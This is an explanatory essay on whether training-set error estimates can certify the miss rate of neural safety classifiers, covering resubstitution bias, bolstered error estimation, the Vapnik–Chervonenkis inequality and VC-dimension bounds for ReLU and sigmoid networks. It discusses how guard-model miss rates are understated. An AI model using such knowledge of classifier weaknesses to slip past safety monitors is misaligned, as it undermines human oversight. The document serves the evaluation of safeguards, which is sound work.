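# Can training-set error estimates certify the miss rate of a neural safety classifier?

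## Training-set error, miss rate and what a certificate has to state

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts, outputs or whole conversations as harmful or harmless. AI companies run them alongside their chatbots and coding agents, where a "harmful" label can block an answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer. A classifier built from a language model is usually called a guard model. The failure that matters most for safety is the miss, a harmful item that the classifier labels harmless. Can a developer put a reliable upper limit on how often misses occur using only the examples that trained the classifier, without a separate labelled test set?

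Training-set error estimates cannot certify the miss rate of neural classifiers of the size now in use. Error on the training set tends to be lower than the true error. Corrections such as bolstering, which spreads each training example into a small cloud of probability and counts the part of the cloud that the classifier gets wrong, can bring the estimate close to the truth on average, but this does not put an upper limit on the miss rate. The theorems linking training error to true error yield no useful limit at realistic sample sizes either, because large neural networks have a very large VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is, defined below). The VC dimension is usually finite for a fixed architecture with bounded input length, so the common explanation that it is infinite and the theorems therefore do not apply is mostly mistaken. A fresh sample of labelled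 harmful items can yield a useful limit, but requires further data collection.

According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had fallen short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed this in November 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which ties the risk of misuse to developers' safeguards and how they test them. Deciding that a classifier has reached a standard requires measuring its miss rate and stating how far off that measurement could be.

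### Thresholds and the two error rates

Most safety classifiers output a score, often between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which an item counts as harmful. Two error rates follow from that choice:

- miss rate = P(labelled harmless | harmful)
- false alarm rate = P(labelled harmful | harmless)

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, calls the miss rate the false negative rate and the false-alarm rate the false positive rate. It associates a high false negative rate with unsafe content reaching users and a high false positive rate with safe content being blocked. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Developers commonly leave the threshold at 0.5, which can be a poor choice. In tests for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, two fine-tuned guard models reached their best combined score for precision and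 recall at a threshold of about 0.1. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, so recall equals one minus the miss rate. Because the miss rate depends on the threshold, any report of it should state the threshold used.

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model assess its own conversations for misuse. The model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The implied miss rate of 22% is relative to that stronger classifier, so it excludes harmful conversations that both systems missed.

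Overall error, the share of all items that a classifier labels wrongly, barely reflects the miss rate when harmful items are rare, as they usually are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of messages with indicators of suicidal thinking or intent at about 0.05%, and those with possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.01%. If a classifier should flag 0.05% of items, a million messages contain 500 to catch and 999,500 to leave alone. The classifiers in the table are hypothetical, though the third uses the two error rates from Zhang and colleagues.

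| Classifier | Misses | Miss rate | False alarms | False alarm rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 500 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Cautious | 250 | 50% | 100 | 0.01% | 0.035% |
| Moderate | 110 | 22% | 9,995 | 1% | 1.01% |
| Sensitive | 5 | 1% | 9,995 | 1% | 1.00% |

A classifier that never flags anything is right 99.95% of the time. Cutting the miss rate from 22% to 1% barely moves the overall error, because false alarms swamp it. (They also swamp the reviewers: of the 10,385 messages that the moderate classifier flags, fewer than 4% belong there.) The arithmetic behind the table is

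overall error = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate,

where p is the share of harmful items. It follows that the miss rate can be as high as the overall error divided by p. With p at 0.05%, somebody who wants to show a miss rate below 10% by way of the overall error has to show that the overall error is below 0.005%. It is generally better to bound the miss rate directly, using harmful items alone, and the sample size that counts is then the number of harmful items.

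Production figures can mislead in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to more compute-intensive ones. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, that rate is informative about false alarms, but it is compatible with almost any miss rate.

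### Why training-set error runs low

The resubstitution estimate of a classifier's error rate is the fraction of its training items that the trained classifier labels wrongly. Ghane and Braga-Neto (2021), in *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation*, credit it to a 1947 paper by C. Smith on statistical discrimination. The version for the miss rate is the fraction of harmful training items that the classifier labels wrongly. The estimate is attractive because it needs only one pass over data the developer already has, and every scarce harmful example can go into training.

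The usual alternative is to measure error on held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used for training, model selection or threshold setting. This estimate is right on average only if the test data are independent of the training data and the developer uses them once, as *Generalized Resubstitution for Regression Error Estimation* (2024) stresses.

Resubstitution fails that condition by construction. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate classifiers, each with a true miss rate of 20%, whose errors are independent of one another, and keeps the one that misses the fewest of 50 harmful training items. A typical candidate misses about ten. In roughly seven out of ten such selections, the chosen classifier misses two or fewer, for an apparent miss rate of 4% or less. Its true miss rate is still 20%, and its better result on the training items is due to chance.

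The argument does not depend on those numbers. For any one classifier fixed in advance, training-set error equals true error on average. Let B be the classifier in the family with the lowest true error. A training procedure that minimises training-set error chooses a classifier whose training-set error is no higher than B's, and so on average no higher than B's true error. The chosen classifier's true error cannot be lower than B's, so its training-set error is, on average, at or below its own true error. Neural networks minimise a smooth loss instead of a count of errors, so the proof does not strictly apply to them, but their training pushes training-set error down in the same way.

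Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, showed that the gap between training-set error and true error depends on how strongly each training label influences the prediction for that same item. In one example, a two-parameter model uses distance to predict whether a professional football player's field-goal attempts succeed. On 100 kicks, the training-set error was 31%, and its estimated shortfall from the true error was only 1.2 percentage points. On a random 20 of the same kicks, the error was 40% and the estimated shortfall was 6.6 points. In the extreme case of a model that memorises its training set, each label fully determines its own prediction, and the training-set error is zero whatever the true error is.

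Statisticians describe an estimator's accuracy through its deviation, the estimate minus the true error. Both parts vary from one training set to the next, since new data produce a new classifier with a new true error. The bias is the average deviation. When it is negative the estimator has an optimistic bias, and the size of that bias is the amount by which the estimate falls, on average, below the true error rate. The deviation variance measures how much the deviation scatters around its average. Root-mean-square error (RMS) combines the two:

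RMS = √(bias² + deviation variance).

*Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (Efron, 1983) reports simulations of a simple linear classifier with five predictors. With 14 training cases, its training-set error averaged 7.2% over 1,000 trials, while its true error averaged 25.0%. In the main run of 100 trials, training-set error was below true error by an average of 18.4 points, with a standard deviation of 9.9, which makes an RMS error of about 21 points, most of it bias. With 20 training cases, the 1,000-trial averages were 9.9% and 21.9%, a smaller gap but still larger than the training-set error itself.

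All of this assumes independent and identically distributed sampling, meaning that each training item is a separate random draw from one unknown distribution and future items come from the same distribution. Safety data fit neither part of this assumption well. Developers often generate training prompts in batches from templates or with another model, so the prompts resemble one another more than independent draws would. People who want to get past a classifier also change what they write, so future items may come from a different distribution.

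### Shattering and VC dimension

Selecting from 1,000 candidates already produced a bad estimate, and training a neural network selects from vastly more. The estimate's reliability depends on how many different labellings of the data the candidates can produce, which need not grow with the number of candidates. VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this variety.

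A linear classifier in the plane draws a straight line and labels one side harmful and the other harmless. Three points that do not lie on a common line have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and for each one some line puts the harmful points on one side and the harmless points on the other. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, so linear classifiers shatter these three points.

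Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate a harmful inner point from harmless corners, because a line with all three corners on one side has the whole triangle on that side. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate a harmful diagonal pair from a harmless one, because the diagonals cross. If three or more of the points lie on a common line, no line can separate them when their labels alternate. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set it can shatter, so lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. Ghane and Braga-Neto note that linear classifiers on d numerical features have VC dimension d + 1.

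The VC dimension is a worst-case measure, because one shatterable set is enough to establish it. It also differs from the number of parameters. The rule that labels a number x harmful when sin(ax) is positive has one adjustable parameter, a, but can shatter sets of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite.

If a family of classifiers can shatter the training items, it can fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on those items is no evidence about new ones. If the family's VC dimension is finite, it cannot shatter a large enough sample, and as the sample grows, training-set frequencies approach true probabilities for all classifiers in the family at once. This is called uniform convergence. It covers whichever classifier training picks, whereas the ordinary law of large numbers applies only to a classifier fixed before anyone sees the data.

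### Good on average, consistent, certified

Claims about error estimates come in different strengths, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An estimate with almost no bias is accurate on average but can still be far off in a single case. In a simulation with 20 training cases, Efron found an average training-set error of 25.4% against a true error of 34.2%, and the estimate was too low in 80% of 100 trials. Adding an estimate of the bias removed the shortfall on average, but the corrected figure was still too low in 54% of trials. An unbiased estimate should be too low about that often, so a developer who reported it as an upper limit would be wrong roughly half the time. Removing the bias also doesn't make individual estimates precise. In Efron's five-predictor simulation with 14 cases, adding the exact average shortfall to every estimate still left a root-mean-square error of about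 10 percentage points, when the true error was around 25%.

An error estimate is consistent if it approaches the true error as the sample grows without limit. Finite VC dimension yields consistency results for resubstitution and its smoothed variants, but these results alone don't show how accurate the estimate is at any particular sample size. For example, an estimator that returned zero for every sample smaller than a billion items, and the training-set error for all other samples, would be as consistent as the training-set error itself.

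A certificate is an upper limit on the miss rate that holds with a stated probability, under stated assumptions, at the sample size used. At the 95% level, at most one in twenty randomly drawn training or test sets may produce a limit below the true miss rate. The certificate must include the classifier's threshold and a description of the harmful items it covers, because a limit for toxic comments does not apply to requests about weapons. The limit must also be low enough to be useful. A bound such as "at most 100%", which is always valid but uninformative, is called vacuous.

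The literature also uses the word "certificate" in other ways. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They set a "pessimistic" threshold for each classifier at the lowest score among 100 harmful items and described this as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed dataset. The description is accurate, but the guarantee is a form of resubstitution, because the threshold is checked on the same items used to set it. When they scored 10,000 known-harmful items, the lowest scores were 0.070, 0.002 and 0.003, against pessimistic thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80, so every classifier missed harmful items. By binomial arithmetic, 100 independent harmful items could have supported a claim that the miss rate was at most about 3%, with 95% confidence.

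Kezins and colleagues also compute probabilistic certificates. They fit Gaussian distributions to the classifier's internal representations of the 10,000 harmful items and calculate how much of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. For BERT at its pessimistic threshold the result, to two decimals, is 100%, even though at least one of the items used in the fit scored below that threshold. The percentage is exact for the fitted distribution, but limiting the miss rate would also require a bound on how much that distribution can differ from real harmful items.

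## How training-set estimates are corrected, and the theorem behind them

Kezins and colleagues replaced 10,000 harmful items with one fitted Gaussian distribution. Bolstering stays closer to the data by placing a cloud of probability around each training point and using the clouds together to approximate the unknown distribution of future items. *A feature selection approach for identification of signature genes from SAGE data*, a paper on gene expression, credits Kim and colleagues with the idea of spreading samples out. Braga-Neto and Dougherty (2004) generalised it in *Bolstered error estimation* and added a rule for the size of the clouds. The gene researchers had too few samples to set any aside for testing, as might a developer who has only a few hundred examples of a rare kind of harm.

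### One cloud per training point

A harmful item that the classifier barely catches counts the same in the training-set miss rate as one it catches easily. But if a harmful item sits just inside the flagged region, similar items probably sit just outside it. Bolstering is a way of counting them.

Suppose each item is a list of d numbers, called its features, and the training set contains n harmful items x₁, …, xₙ. From here on, n counts only harmful items. The calculation has three steps.

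1. Centre a probability density pᵢ on each harmful item xᵢ. This density is the bolstering kernel, and it is usually Gaussian.
2. Find the share cᵢ of the kernel's mass that falls in the region the classifier labels harmless, which is the integral of pᵢ over that region.
3. Average the shares: bolstered miss rate = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n.

An item deep inside the flagged region contributes almost nothing, and an item exactly on a flat boundary contributes one half. If the kernels shrink to single points, every share becomes 0 or 1 and the estimate equals the plain training-set miss rate.

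For a neural network, the integral in step 2 has no formula. The usual substitute is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws M random points from each kernel, runs the classifier on them and computes the share it labels harmless. Ghane and Braga-Neto drew 100 points per training item. With 10,000 harmful items, that means a million runs of the classifier, which still takes far less compute than retraining it. Drawing more points can make the sampling noise as small as the developer likes, but it adds no new harmful items. If 1% of harmful traffic belongs to a distinct cluster, a random sample of 100 harmful items has a 37% chance of containing none of it, and then no kernel lies near that cluster.

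### The width decides the answer

A Gaussian kernel with the same spread in every direction has one setting, its width (the standard deviation σ). As σ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the training-set miss rate. As σ grows, the share of each cloud on the far side of a flat boundary approaches half, so the estimate approaches 50% regardless of the data. Some intermediate width usually cancels the optimistic bias, but it is difficult to find without knowing the true miss rate.

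Braga-Neto and Dougherty's rule takes the width from the spacing of the data. New harmful items should land about as far from the training items as the training items lie from one another. So the developer finds the distance from each harmful item to its nearest harmful neighbour and averages these distances to get D. The kernel should then be wide enough that half of its draws land within D of the centre. For a Gaussian of width 1 in d dimensions, the median distance of a draw from the centre is a constant α_d, which is 0.674 in one dimension, 1.177 in two and 2.086 in five. Widths scale distances in proportion, so the rule is

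σ = D / α_d.

Suppose four harmful training items have a single feature x, with values 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and a classifier flags every item with x above 0. It catches all four, so the training-set miss rate is 0%. Each item is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, so D = 0.5 and the rule gives σ = 0.5 / 0.674 = 0.742. The share of each kernel below zero is Φ(−xᵢ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. These shares are 25.0%, 8.9%, 2.2% and 0.4%, and the corrected miss rate is their average, 9.1%.

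Other widths are easy to defend. *Generalized Resubstitution for Regression Error Estimation*, by Diego Marcondes and Ulisses Braga-Neto, treats the rule as an application of the method of moments, a standard way of fitting a parameter by matching averages. This replaces the median distance with the mean, which changes the constant in one dimension to about 0.80. It also gives an exact version, which requires D to equal the average distance from a draw to the nearest training item, whichever item that is.

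| Kernel width | Where the width comes from | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain training-set error | 0% |
| 0.5 | Equal to D | 4.6% |
| 0.627 | D divided by the mean distance | 6.9% |
| 0.742 | D divided by the median distance (the original rule) | 9.1% |
| 1 | A round number | 13.9% |
| 1.155 | Exact matching of average distances | 16.6% |

Every row uses the same data and classifier, but three versions of one principle give estimates of 6.9%, 9.1% and 16.6%. Using the median instead of the mean makes little difference in higher dimensions, because the two constants already differ by less than 2% in five dimensions. Exact matching can make a larger difference. The 2024 preprint of the regression paper describes the shortcut with the mean as giving wider kernels than exact matching, but the inequality it proves implies narrower ones. A draw is never farther from its nearest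 training item than from its own centre, so exact matching needs a larger width to reach the same average distance. In the preprint's two-dimensional illustration, where D is 0.24, exact matching gives a width of 0.31 and the shortcut would give 0.19.

None of these figures is an upper limit. Even if the classifier had been final before the four items were collected, catching all four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 53%.

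The rule also uses only the distances between training items and no information about the classifier, although the bias it is meant to cancel depends on how tightly the classifier has fitted those items. Sima, Braga-Neto and Dougherty (2011), in *High-dimensional bolstered error estimation*, computed the best width for a range of settings and found that it depends on the classification rule, the sample size and the number of features, both before and after feature selection. The best width varied little with the model that generated the data, which let them suggest widths for real problems. They also report that the original rule works well with few features and can deteriorate with many.

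Duplicates in the training set can cancel the correction. Suppose each of the four items appears twice, as can happen when developers generate prompts from templates. Every item then has a neighbour at distance zero, so D and σ are both zero and the estimate falls back to 0%. Near-duplicates have nearly the same effect. A developer could remove them first, but would then have to choose how similar two prompts may be before one is removed, and that choice sets the width.

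### Leaving the missed items alone

Bolstering makes items that the classifier catches add more to the estimated miss rate and items that it misses add less. If we add a fifth harmful item at −0.5, which the classifier misses, the average nearest-neighbour distance rises to 0.6 and the rule's width to 0.89. The training-set miss rate is now 20%. About 71% of the new item's kernel lies below zero, so the item counts as 0.71 of a miss. With the contributions of the caught items included, the bolstered miss rate is 23.8%.

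If the classifier has overfitted, the training-set estimate is already too low, and counting each miss as less than a full error lowers it further. Vu and Braga-Neto (2010) describe a remedy called semi-bolstering in *Small-Sample Error Estimation for Bagged Classification Rules*. It places kernels only on correctly classified items and counts every missed item in full. In the five-point example, it gives an estimate of 29.5%. Ghane and Braga-Neto recommend it over ordinary bolstering for very complex, overfitting classifiers.

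That description seems to fit a large neural network, but semi-bolstering makes no difference if the network labels its whole training set correctly. There are then no missed items to leave unbolstered, so the semi-bolstered estimate is identical to the bolstered one.

### Smoothing the labels

Bolstering moves the items and keeps their labels. The posterior-probability estimate does the reverse. It leaves each item in place and replaces its label with an estimated probability of each label. For overall error across N training items of both kinds, it is

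estimated error = (1/N) × the sum, over training items, of the estimated probability that the item's true label differs from the classifier's.

One way to estimate these probabilities is to take each training item's k nearest training items, counting the item itself, and compute the share whose labels disagree with the classifier's output. With k = 1, the only neighbour is the item itself, and the estimate is plain training-set error. Ghane and Braga-Neto prove that this version is consistent if k tends to 1 as the sample grows. Since k is a whole number, it must then eventually equal 1, which leaves plain training-set error with no correction. They also define a combined estimator that smooths features and labels together.

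A developer of a safety classifier might use the classifier's own scores as the probabilities, instead of using the neighbours. The estimated miss rate is then the sum of the scores of the passed items divided by the sum of all scores. Suppose a classifier passes 900 items, each with a score of 0.001, and flags 100 items, each with a score of 0.99. The estimate is 0.9 misses among 99.9 harmful items, a miss rate of 0.9%. If the scores of the flagged items are accurate but 1% of the passed items are harmful, there are nine misses among 108 harmful items, and the true miss rate is 8.3%.

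That calculation uses no labels after training, so its estimate of the miss rate is too low when the classifier is overconfident. Training tends to push a network's scores on the training items towards 0 and 1, which makes those scores especially unsuitable for the estimate.

### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality

All these estimators measure the classifier's error on some smoothed version of the training data. Ghane and Braga-Neto call the family generalized resubstitution. Their consistency theorem relies on a much older result by Vapnik and Chervonenkis about the unsmoothed data.

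Let V be the VC dimension of a family of classifiers. For each classifier in the family, compare its miss rate on n randomly drawn harmful items with its true miss rate, and let G be the largest gap found anywhere in the family. For every t above zero,

P(G > t) ≤ 8 (n + 1)^V e^(−nt²/32).

For any one labelling rule fixed in advance, the chance that its frequency in the sample is far from its true probability falls exponentially with n, which accounts for the factor e^(−nt²/32) in the bound. The family may contain infinitely many classifiers, but they can label n points in at most (n + 1)^V different ways, so only that many chances of a large gap need to be added up. The exponential factor shrinks faster than this power of n grows, so for any finite V the bound tends to zero as n increases.

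Ghane and Braga-Neto state the inequality for overall error, with n counting all training items. Applying the same result to the harmful items alone gives the version for the miss rate. This works because, given their number, the harmful items are independent draws from the distribution of harmful items, and the sets of inputs that the classifiers label harmless have the same VC dimension as the classifiers. The inequality holds even though the harmful training items influence which classifier comes out of training, because it covers every classifier in the family at once. The family must therefore include every classifier the developer might have ended up with, including those with other thresholds, and those with other architectures if the developer tried several.

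The inequality does produce a certificate in the sense of the previous section. Set the right-hand side to 5% and solve for t:

t = √( 32 × [ln 160 + V ln(n + 1)] / n ).

With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is then at most the training-set miss rate plus t. For straight lines in the plane, with V = 3, the allowance t comes to

- 123 percentage points with 500 harmful items
- 32 points with 10,000
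- 11 points with 100,000
- 5 points with about 574,000

The first of these limits is vacuous, and collecting even 500 harmful items would take about a million random messages at the earlier rate of 0.05%. Later versions of the inequality have better constants, but a text classifier needs a far richer family than straight lines. A richer family has a larger V, and t grows roughly with the square root of V.

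### The consistency theorem

A smoothed estimate adds a second source of error, the difference between the smoothed data and the actual data. Ghane and Braga-Neto's theorem has three conditions:

- The problem has two classes.
- The family of classifiers has finite VC dimension.
- As the sample grows, the smoothed measure converges to the plain one uniformly over the family. That is, the largest difference between smoothed and plain training-set error, across all classifiers in the family, tends to zero with probability one.

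For any data distribution, the smoothed estimate is then consistent and its average bias tends to zero. A safety classifier that sorts harmful items into several categories meets the first condition if only the harmful-or-harmless decision counts.

The proof is short. For any classifier in the family,

|smoothed estimate − true error| ≤ |smoothed estimate − plain estimate| + |plain estimate − true error|.

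The third condition ensures that the first term on the right converges to zero uniformly over all classifiers. The second term does too, because the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality bounds the probability of a gap larger than any given t at each sample size. These bounds have a finite sum over all sample sizes, so with probability one, gaps larger than t stop occurring beyond some sample size. The trained classifier belongs to the family, so its gap also converges to zero. Because error rates lie between 0 and 1, the average gap converges to zero as well, and so does the bias.

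The same argument applies to the miss rate if the smoothing of the harmful items satisfies the third condition over the sets labelled harmless. Only harmful items count towards the sample size, so adding ten million harmless prompts to the training set brings a developer no closer to certifying the miss rate.

All the convergence in the theorem comes from the plain training-set estimate, and the third condition only ensures that smoothing eventually stops affecting it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a bolstered estimate is more accurate than a plain one at any sample size, so the case for bolstering has to come from experiments. Bolstering also doesn't improve the certificate. The developer can compute a limit by adding t to the plain estimate. A limit based on the bolstered estimate would have to add both t and the difference between the two estimates, so it could never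 be lower.

### Do the conditions hold for a text classifier?

A second theorem by Ghane and Braga-Neto applies only to spherical Gaussian kernels whose width follows the nearest-neighbour rule. It requires finite VC dimension, decision boundaries of zero volume, and features whose distribution has a density.

A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so Gaussian noise can't be added to it directly. The noise can instead be added to a numerical representation of the prompt inside the network. But if prompts have bounded length, there are finitely many of them, so the distribution of their representations has no density. Most of the noisy points also don't correspond to any possible prompt, so a classifier's behaviour there may have little to do with its behaviour on real text.

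The general theorem does not need continuous features, and Ghane and Braga-Neto note that discrete kernels are possible. A developer could surround each harmful prompt with a weighted set of paraphrases and compute the weighted share that the classifier misses. The choice of paraphrases would then replace the kernel width, but there is no nearest-neighbour rule for making that choice. The estimated miss rate would fall if the paraphrasing tool made only small changes.

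Avoiding smoothing does not help on discrete data. *Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* analyses the histogram rule, which assigns each possible input the most common label among training items with exactly that input. On average, the rule's training-set error is lower than the error of the best possible classifier, and the optimistic bias tends to be larger when there are many possible inputs relative to the sample size. Almost every free-form prompt in a training set would be unique, so the histogram rule would memorise the set.

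High dimension is a separate obstacle. The Gaussian theorem needs the kernel width to tend to zero, and the width shrinks only as fast as the distance between neighbouring training items. In d dimensions, that distance shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data, which is twice as much in one dimension and about a thousand times as much in ten. In a thousand dimensions, multiplying the sample by a thousand reduces the distance by about 0.7%. Nearest neighbours do converge exponentially fast, as the proof states, for a fixed distance and a large enough n. But the rate depends on the probability of landing within that distance of a given item, which is tiny in high dimension. Real data often lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions than the feature space. The exponent then depends on the dimension of the surface, so the distance may shrink faster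 than these figures suggest.

The constant α_d is also a problem because it grows like the square root of d. With 4,096 features, a plausible number for the internal representations of a language model, it is about 64. Points drawn from the kernel still land at a typical distance D from its centre, but this distance is spread over thousands of directions, so movement towards any particular flat boundary has a standard deviation of only D/64. If every harmful training item lies at least D/10 inside a flat boundary, less than one part in ten billion of each kernel crosses it. Bolstering then gives a miss rate of practically zero, just as plain training-set error does. In their image experiment, Ghane and Braga-Neto avoided spherical kernels, which tend to perform poorly in very high dimension. They gave each pixel its own width, equal to the average nearest-neighbour distance in that pixel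 alone divided by 0.674. Distances within a single feature shrink quickly as data accumulate. However, this kernel treats features as independent and can produce combinations that never occur in real data.

### A gap in the proof for Gaussian kernels

Ghane and Braga-Neto's preprint proves the Gaussian theorem using a stronger condition than the general theorem requires. The kernel around each individual training point must approximate the point itself, uniformly over all classifiers in the family. Linear classifiers violate this condition because, for any training point, some linear classifier has a boundary that runs through the point or immediately beside it. Half of the kernel's mass then lies on each side of the boundary, while the point lies wholly on one side. This gap of one half remains however narrow the kernel becomes.

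If a decision boundary is fixed in advance, a training point falls exactly on it with probability zero, so a small enough ball around the point lies entirely on one side. The proof applies this argument to the worst boundary for the point, chosen after seeing it. The argument fails there because that boundary can be arbitrarily close to the point.

The conclusion still holds for linear classifiers, because the general theorem concerns only the average over all training points, and a flat boundary can pass close to most of them only if the data cluster around it. A point at distance r from the boundary adds at most Φ(−r/σ) to the difference between the smoothed and plain estimates, which is negligible once r is several times σ. As σ shrinks, only points in an ever thinner slab around the boundary matter. If the features have a density, the probability of falling in such a slab tends to zero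 as it thins, uniformly over all positions and angles. The slabs form a family of finite VC dimension, so the share of training points inside them also tends to zero. Families with more intricate boundaries need a separate argument, since a boundary that winds back and forth can come close to many points at once.

### Weaker conditions for regression

*Generalized Resubstitution for Regression Error Estimation* extends the theory from counting errors to general losses, such as the squared difference between a prediction and the true value. It still assumes a finite VC dimension, adapted to losses, but relaxes the requirements on smoothing.

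The simplest relaxation requires the smoothed and plain estimates to converge only for the trained predictor, rather than uniformly across the family. This also applies to classification, and it is a natural condition to test because a developer can compute both estimates and track their difference as the sample size grows. A small difference would show that the smoothing is fading out, but not that either estimate is close to the true value.

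The estimate is also consistent if the loss has bounded second derivatives with respect to the data, each kernel has its mean at its training point, and the kernel's variance tends to zero. In a Taylor expansion around the training point, the first-order term averages to zero because the kernel is centred there, and the remainder is at most a constant times the variance. This result may cover a classifier's training loss, if that loss is smooth, but it does not cover the miss rate, because a miss count jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and has no derivatives there.

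A simple example contradicts the 2024 preprint's further claim that Gaussian bolstering can be consistent even if the kernel never shrinks, provided that all kernels share one covariance matrix and the smoothed losses keep a bounded VC dimension. If true, the claim would be very useful in high dimension, where kernels barely shrink. In the example, harmful items follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier flags everything above 0. The true miss rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Bolstering with a fixed width of 1 amounts to adding independent noise with standard deviation 1 to every item, which raises the variance from 1 to 2. As the sample grows, the estimate converges to Φ(−2/√2), or 7.9%.

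The proof misapplies a symmetry of Gaussian densities. A Gaussian centred at a has the same density at b as one centred at b has at a. The preceding result in the preprint requires this symmetry for densities measured relative to the data distribution, where it generally fails unless the data are spread evenly.

In this example the estimate is too high, which would be the tolerable kind of error for a safety classifier. The estimate can also be too low. Noise moves more probability mass out of crowded regions than into them, so the estimate falls if the harmful items crowd on the harmless side of the boundary. With harmful items centred at −1 instead of 2, the classifier misses 84% of them, but the bolstered estimate converges to 76%.

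All the results in the regression paper concern the limit of infinite data, and none gives a rate of convergence. The authors considered deriving rates that would hold for any distribution and any training method, but concluded that these "would be very pessimistic, and therefore have no practical use". They expect sharper bounds to be possible under assumptions about the data or the training method. For a safety classifier, such assumptions would have to describe the distribution of harmful prompts, which the developer largely does not know.

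## Whether neural classifiers have finite VC dimension

The consistency results above require a finite VC dimension. Most safety classifiers have one once a developer fixes the maximum input length and the architecture (the layout of layers and units, which determines the number of weights), even if training can set the weights to any real numbers. The size of the VC dimension depends on the number of weights and the type of network.

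### Counting the labellings of a ReLU network

A common building block of neural networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network of ReLUs has W weights, counting the constants, in L layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that its VC dimension is at most a constant times WL log W.

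The proof counts how many ways the network can label N fixed prompts as its weights vary. The weights have infinitely many settings, but most settings produce the same labels as their neighbours. The main tool is a 1968 lemma by Hugh Warren. If N polynomials of degree at most d share W variables, and N is at least W, then their signs can form at most 2(2eNd/W)^W patterns. A thousand linear polynomials in ten variables can therefore produce at most about 5 × 10²⁷ sign patterns, out of roughly 10³⁰¹ conceivable ones. The proof then counts layer by layer.

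1. Treat the weights as variables. For each prompt, the input to each first-layer unit is a linear function of the weights, and its sign decides whether the unit is on or off. These signs divide the space of weight settings into regions, and Warren's lemma limits the number of regions.
2. Inside one region, every first-layer unit is definitely on or definitely off for each prompt, so the inputs to the second layer are polynomials in the weights. Their signs divide the region further, and the same thing happens at every later layer.
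3. After the last layer, each prompt's score is a single polynomial within each region, and its sign is the label. Warren's lemma limits the number of labellings per region.
4. Multiplying these limits gives at most (4eNL)^(LW) labellings of the N prompts.

To shatter N prompts, the network must be able to produce all 2^N labellings of them. Once N exceeds order WL log W, 2^N is larger than the limit in step 4, so the network cannot shatter that many prompts.

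The result is nearly exact, because some ReLU networks have a VC dimension of order WL log(W/L). Bartlett and colleagues construct them by writing the desired labels into the binary digits of the weights and using the later layers to read the digit that belongs to each input. They also show that a ReLU network can read only about L log(W/L) digits of a number in this way, which limits how many labels each weight can store.

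Their upper bound comes with explicit constants, which makes it possible to work out an example in full. Take a network with 100 input features, two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and one output. It has 7,651 weights. For ReLUs the bound is

V ≤ L + S log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)).

To get S, count for each layer the weights up to and including that layer, and add the counts: 5,050 + 7,600 + 7,651 = 20,301. To get R, multiply each layer's number of units by its position and add: 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 153. The VC dimension is then at most about 284,000. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality of the previous section, solved for the number n of harmful training items at a gap t of 0.05 and 95% confidence, reads

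n = 12,800 × [ln 160 + V ln(n + 1)],

and gives about 92 billion harmful examples. A guard model has around a million times as many weights as this network.

### Sigmoid units and attention

Warren's lemma applies only to polynomials, so it does not cover sigmoid units, because the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), contains an exponential. Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag used a theorem from mathematical logic to prove in 1993 that sigmoid networks have finite VC dimension, but their proof gave no usable bound on its size. *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (Karpinski and Macintyre, 1997) gave one by replacing Warren's lemma with a theorem by Askold Khovanskii, which limits how many separate pieces the solutions of equations with exponentials can form. For a network with W weights and m units, the bound is of order (Wm)². If the small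 network above had sigmoids instead of ReLUs, the leading term would be (7,651 × 101)², or about 6 × 10¹¹, some two million times the ReLU figure.

Much of that difference may come from the method of proof. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) lists a lower bound of order W log W for two-layer sigmoid networks, far below Karpinski and Macintyre's upper bound. It also shows that the VC dimension is only of order W, up to logarithmic factors, when the inputs are whole numbers of limited size, as they are for a small classifier that reads word counts.

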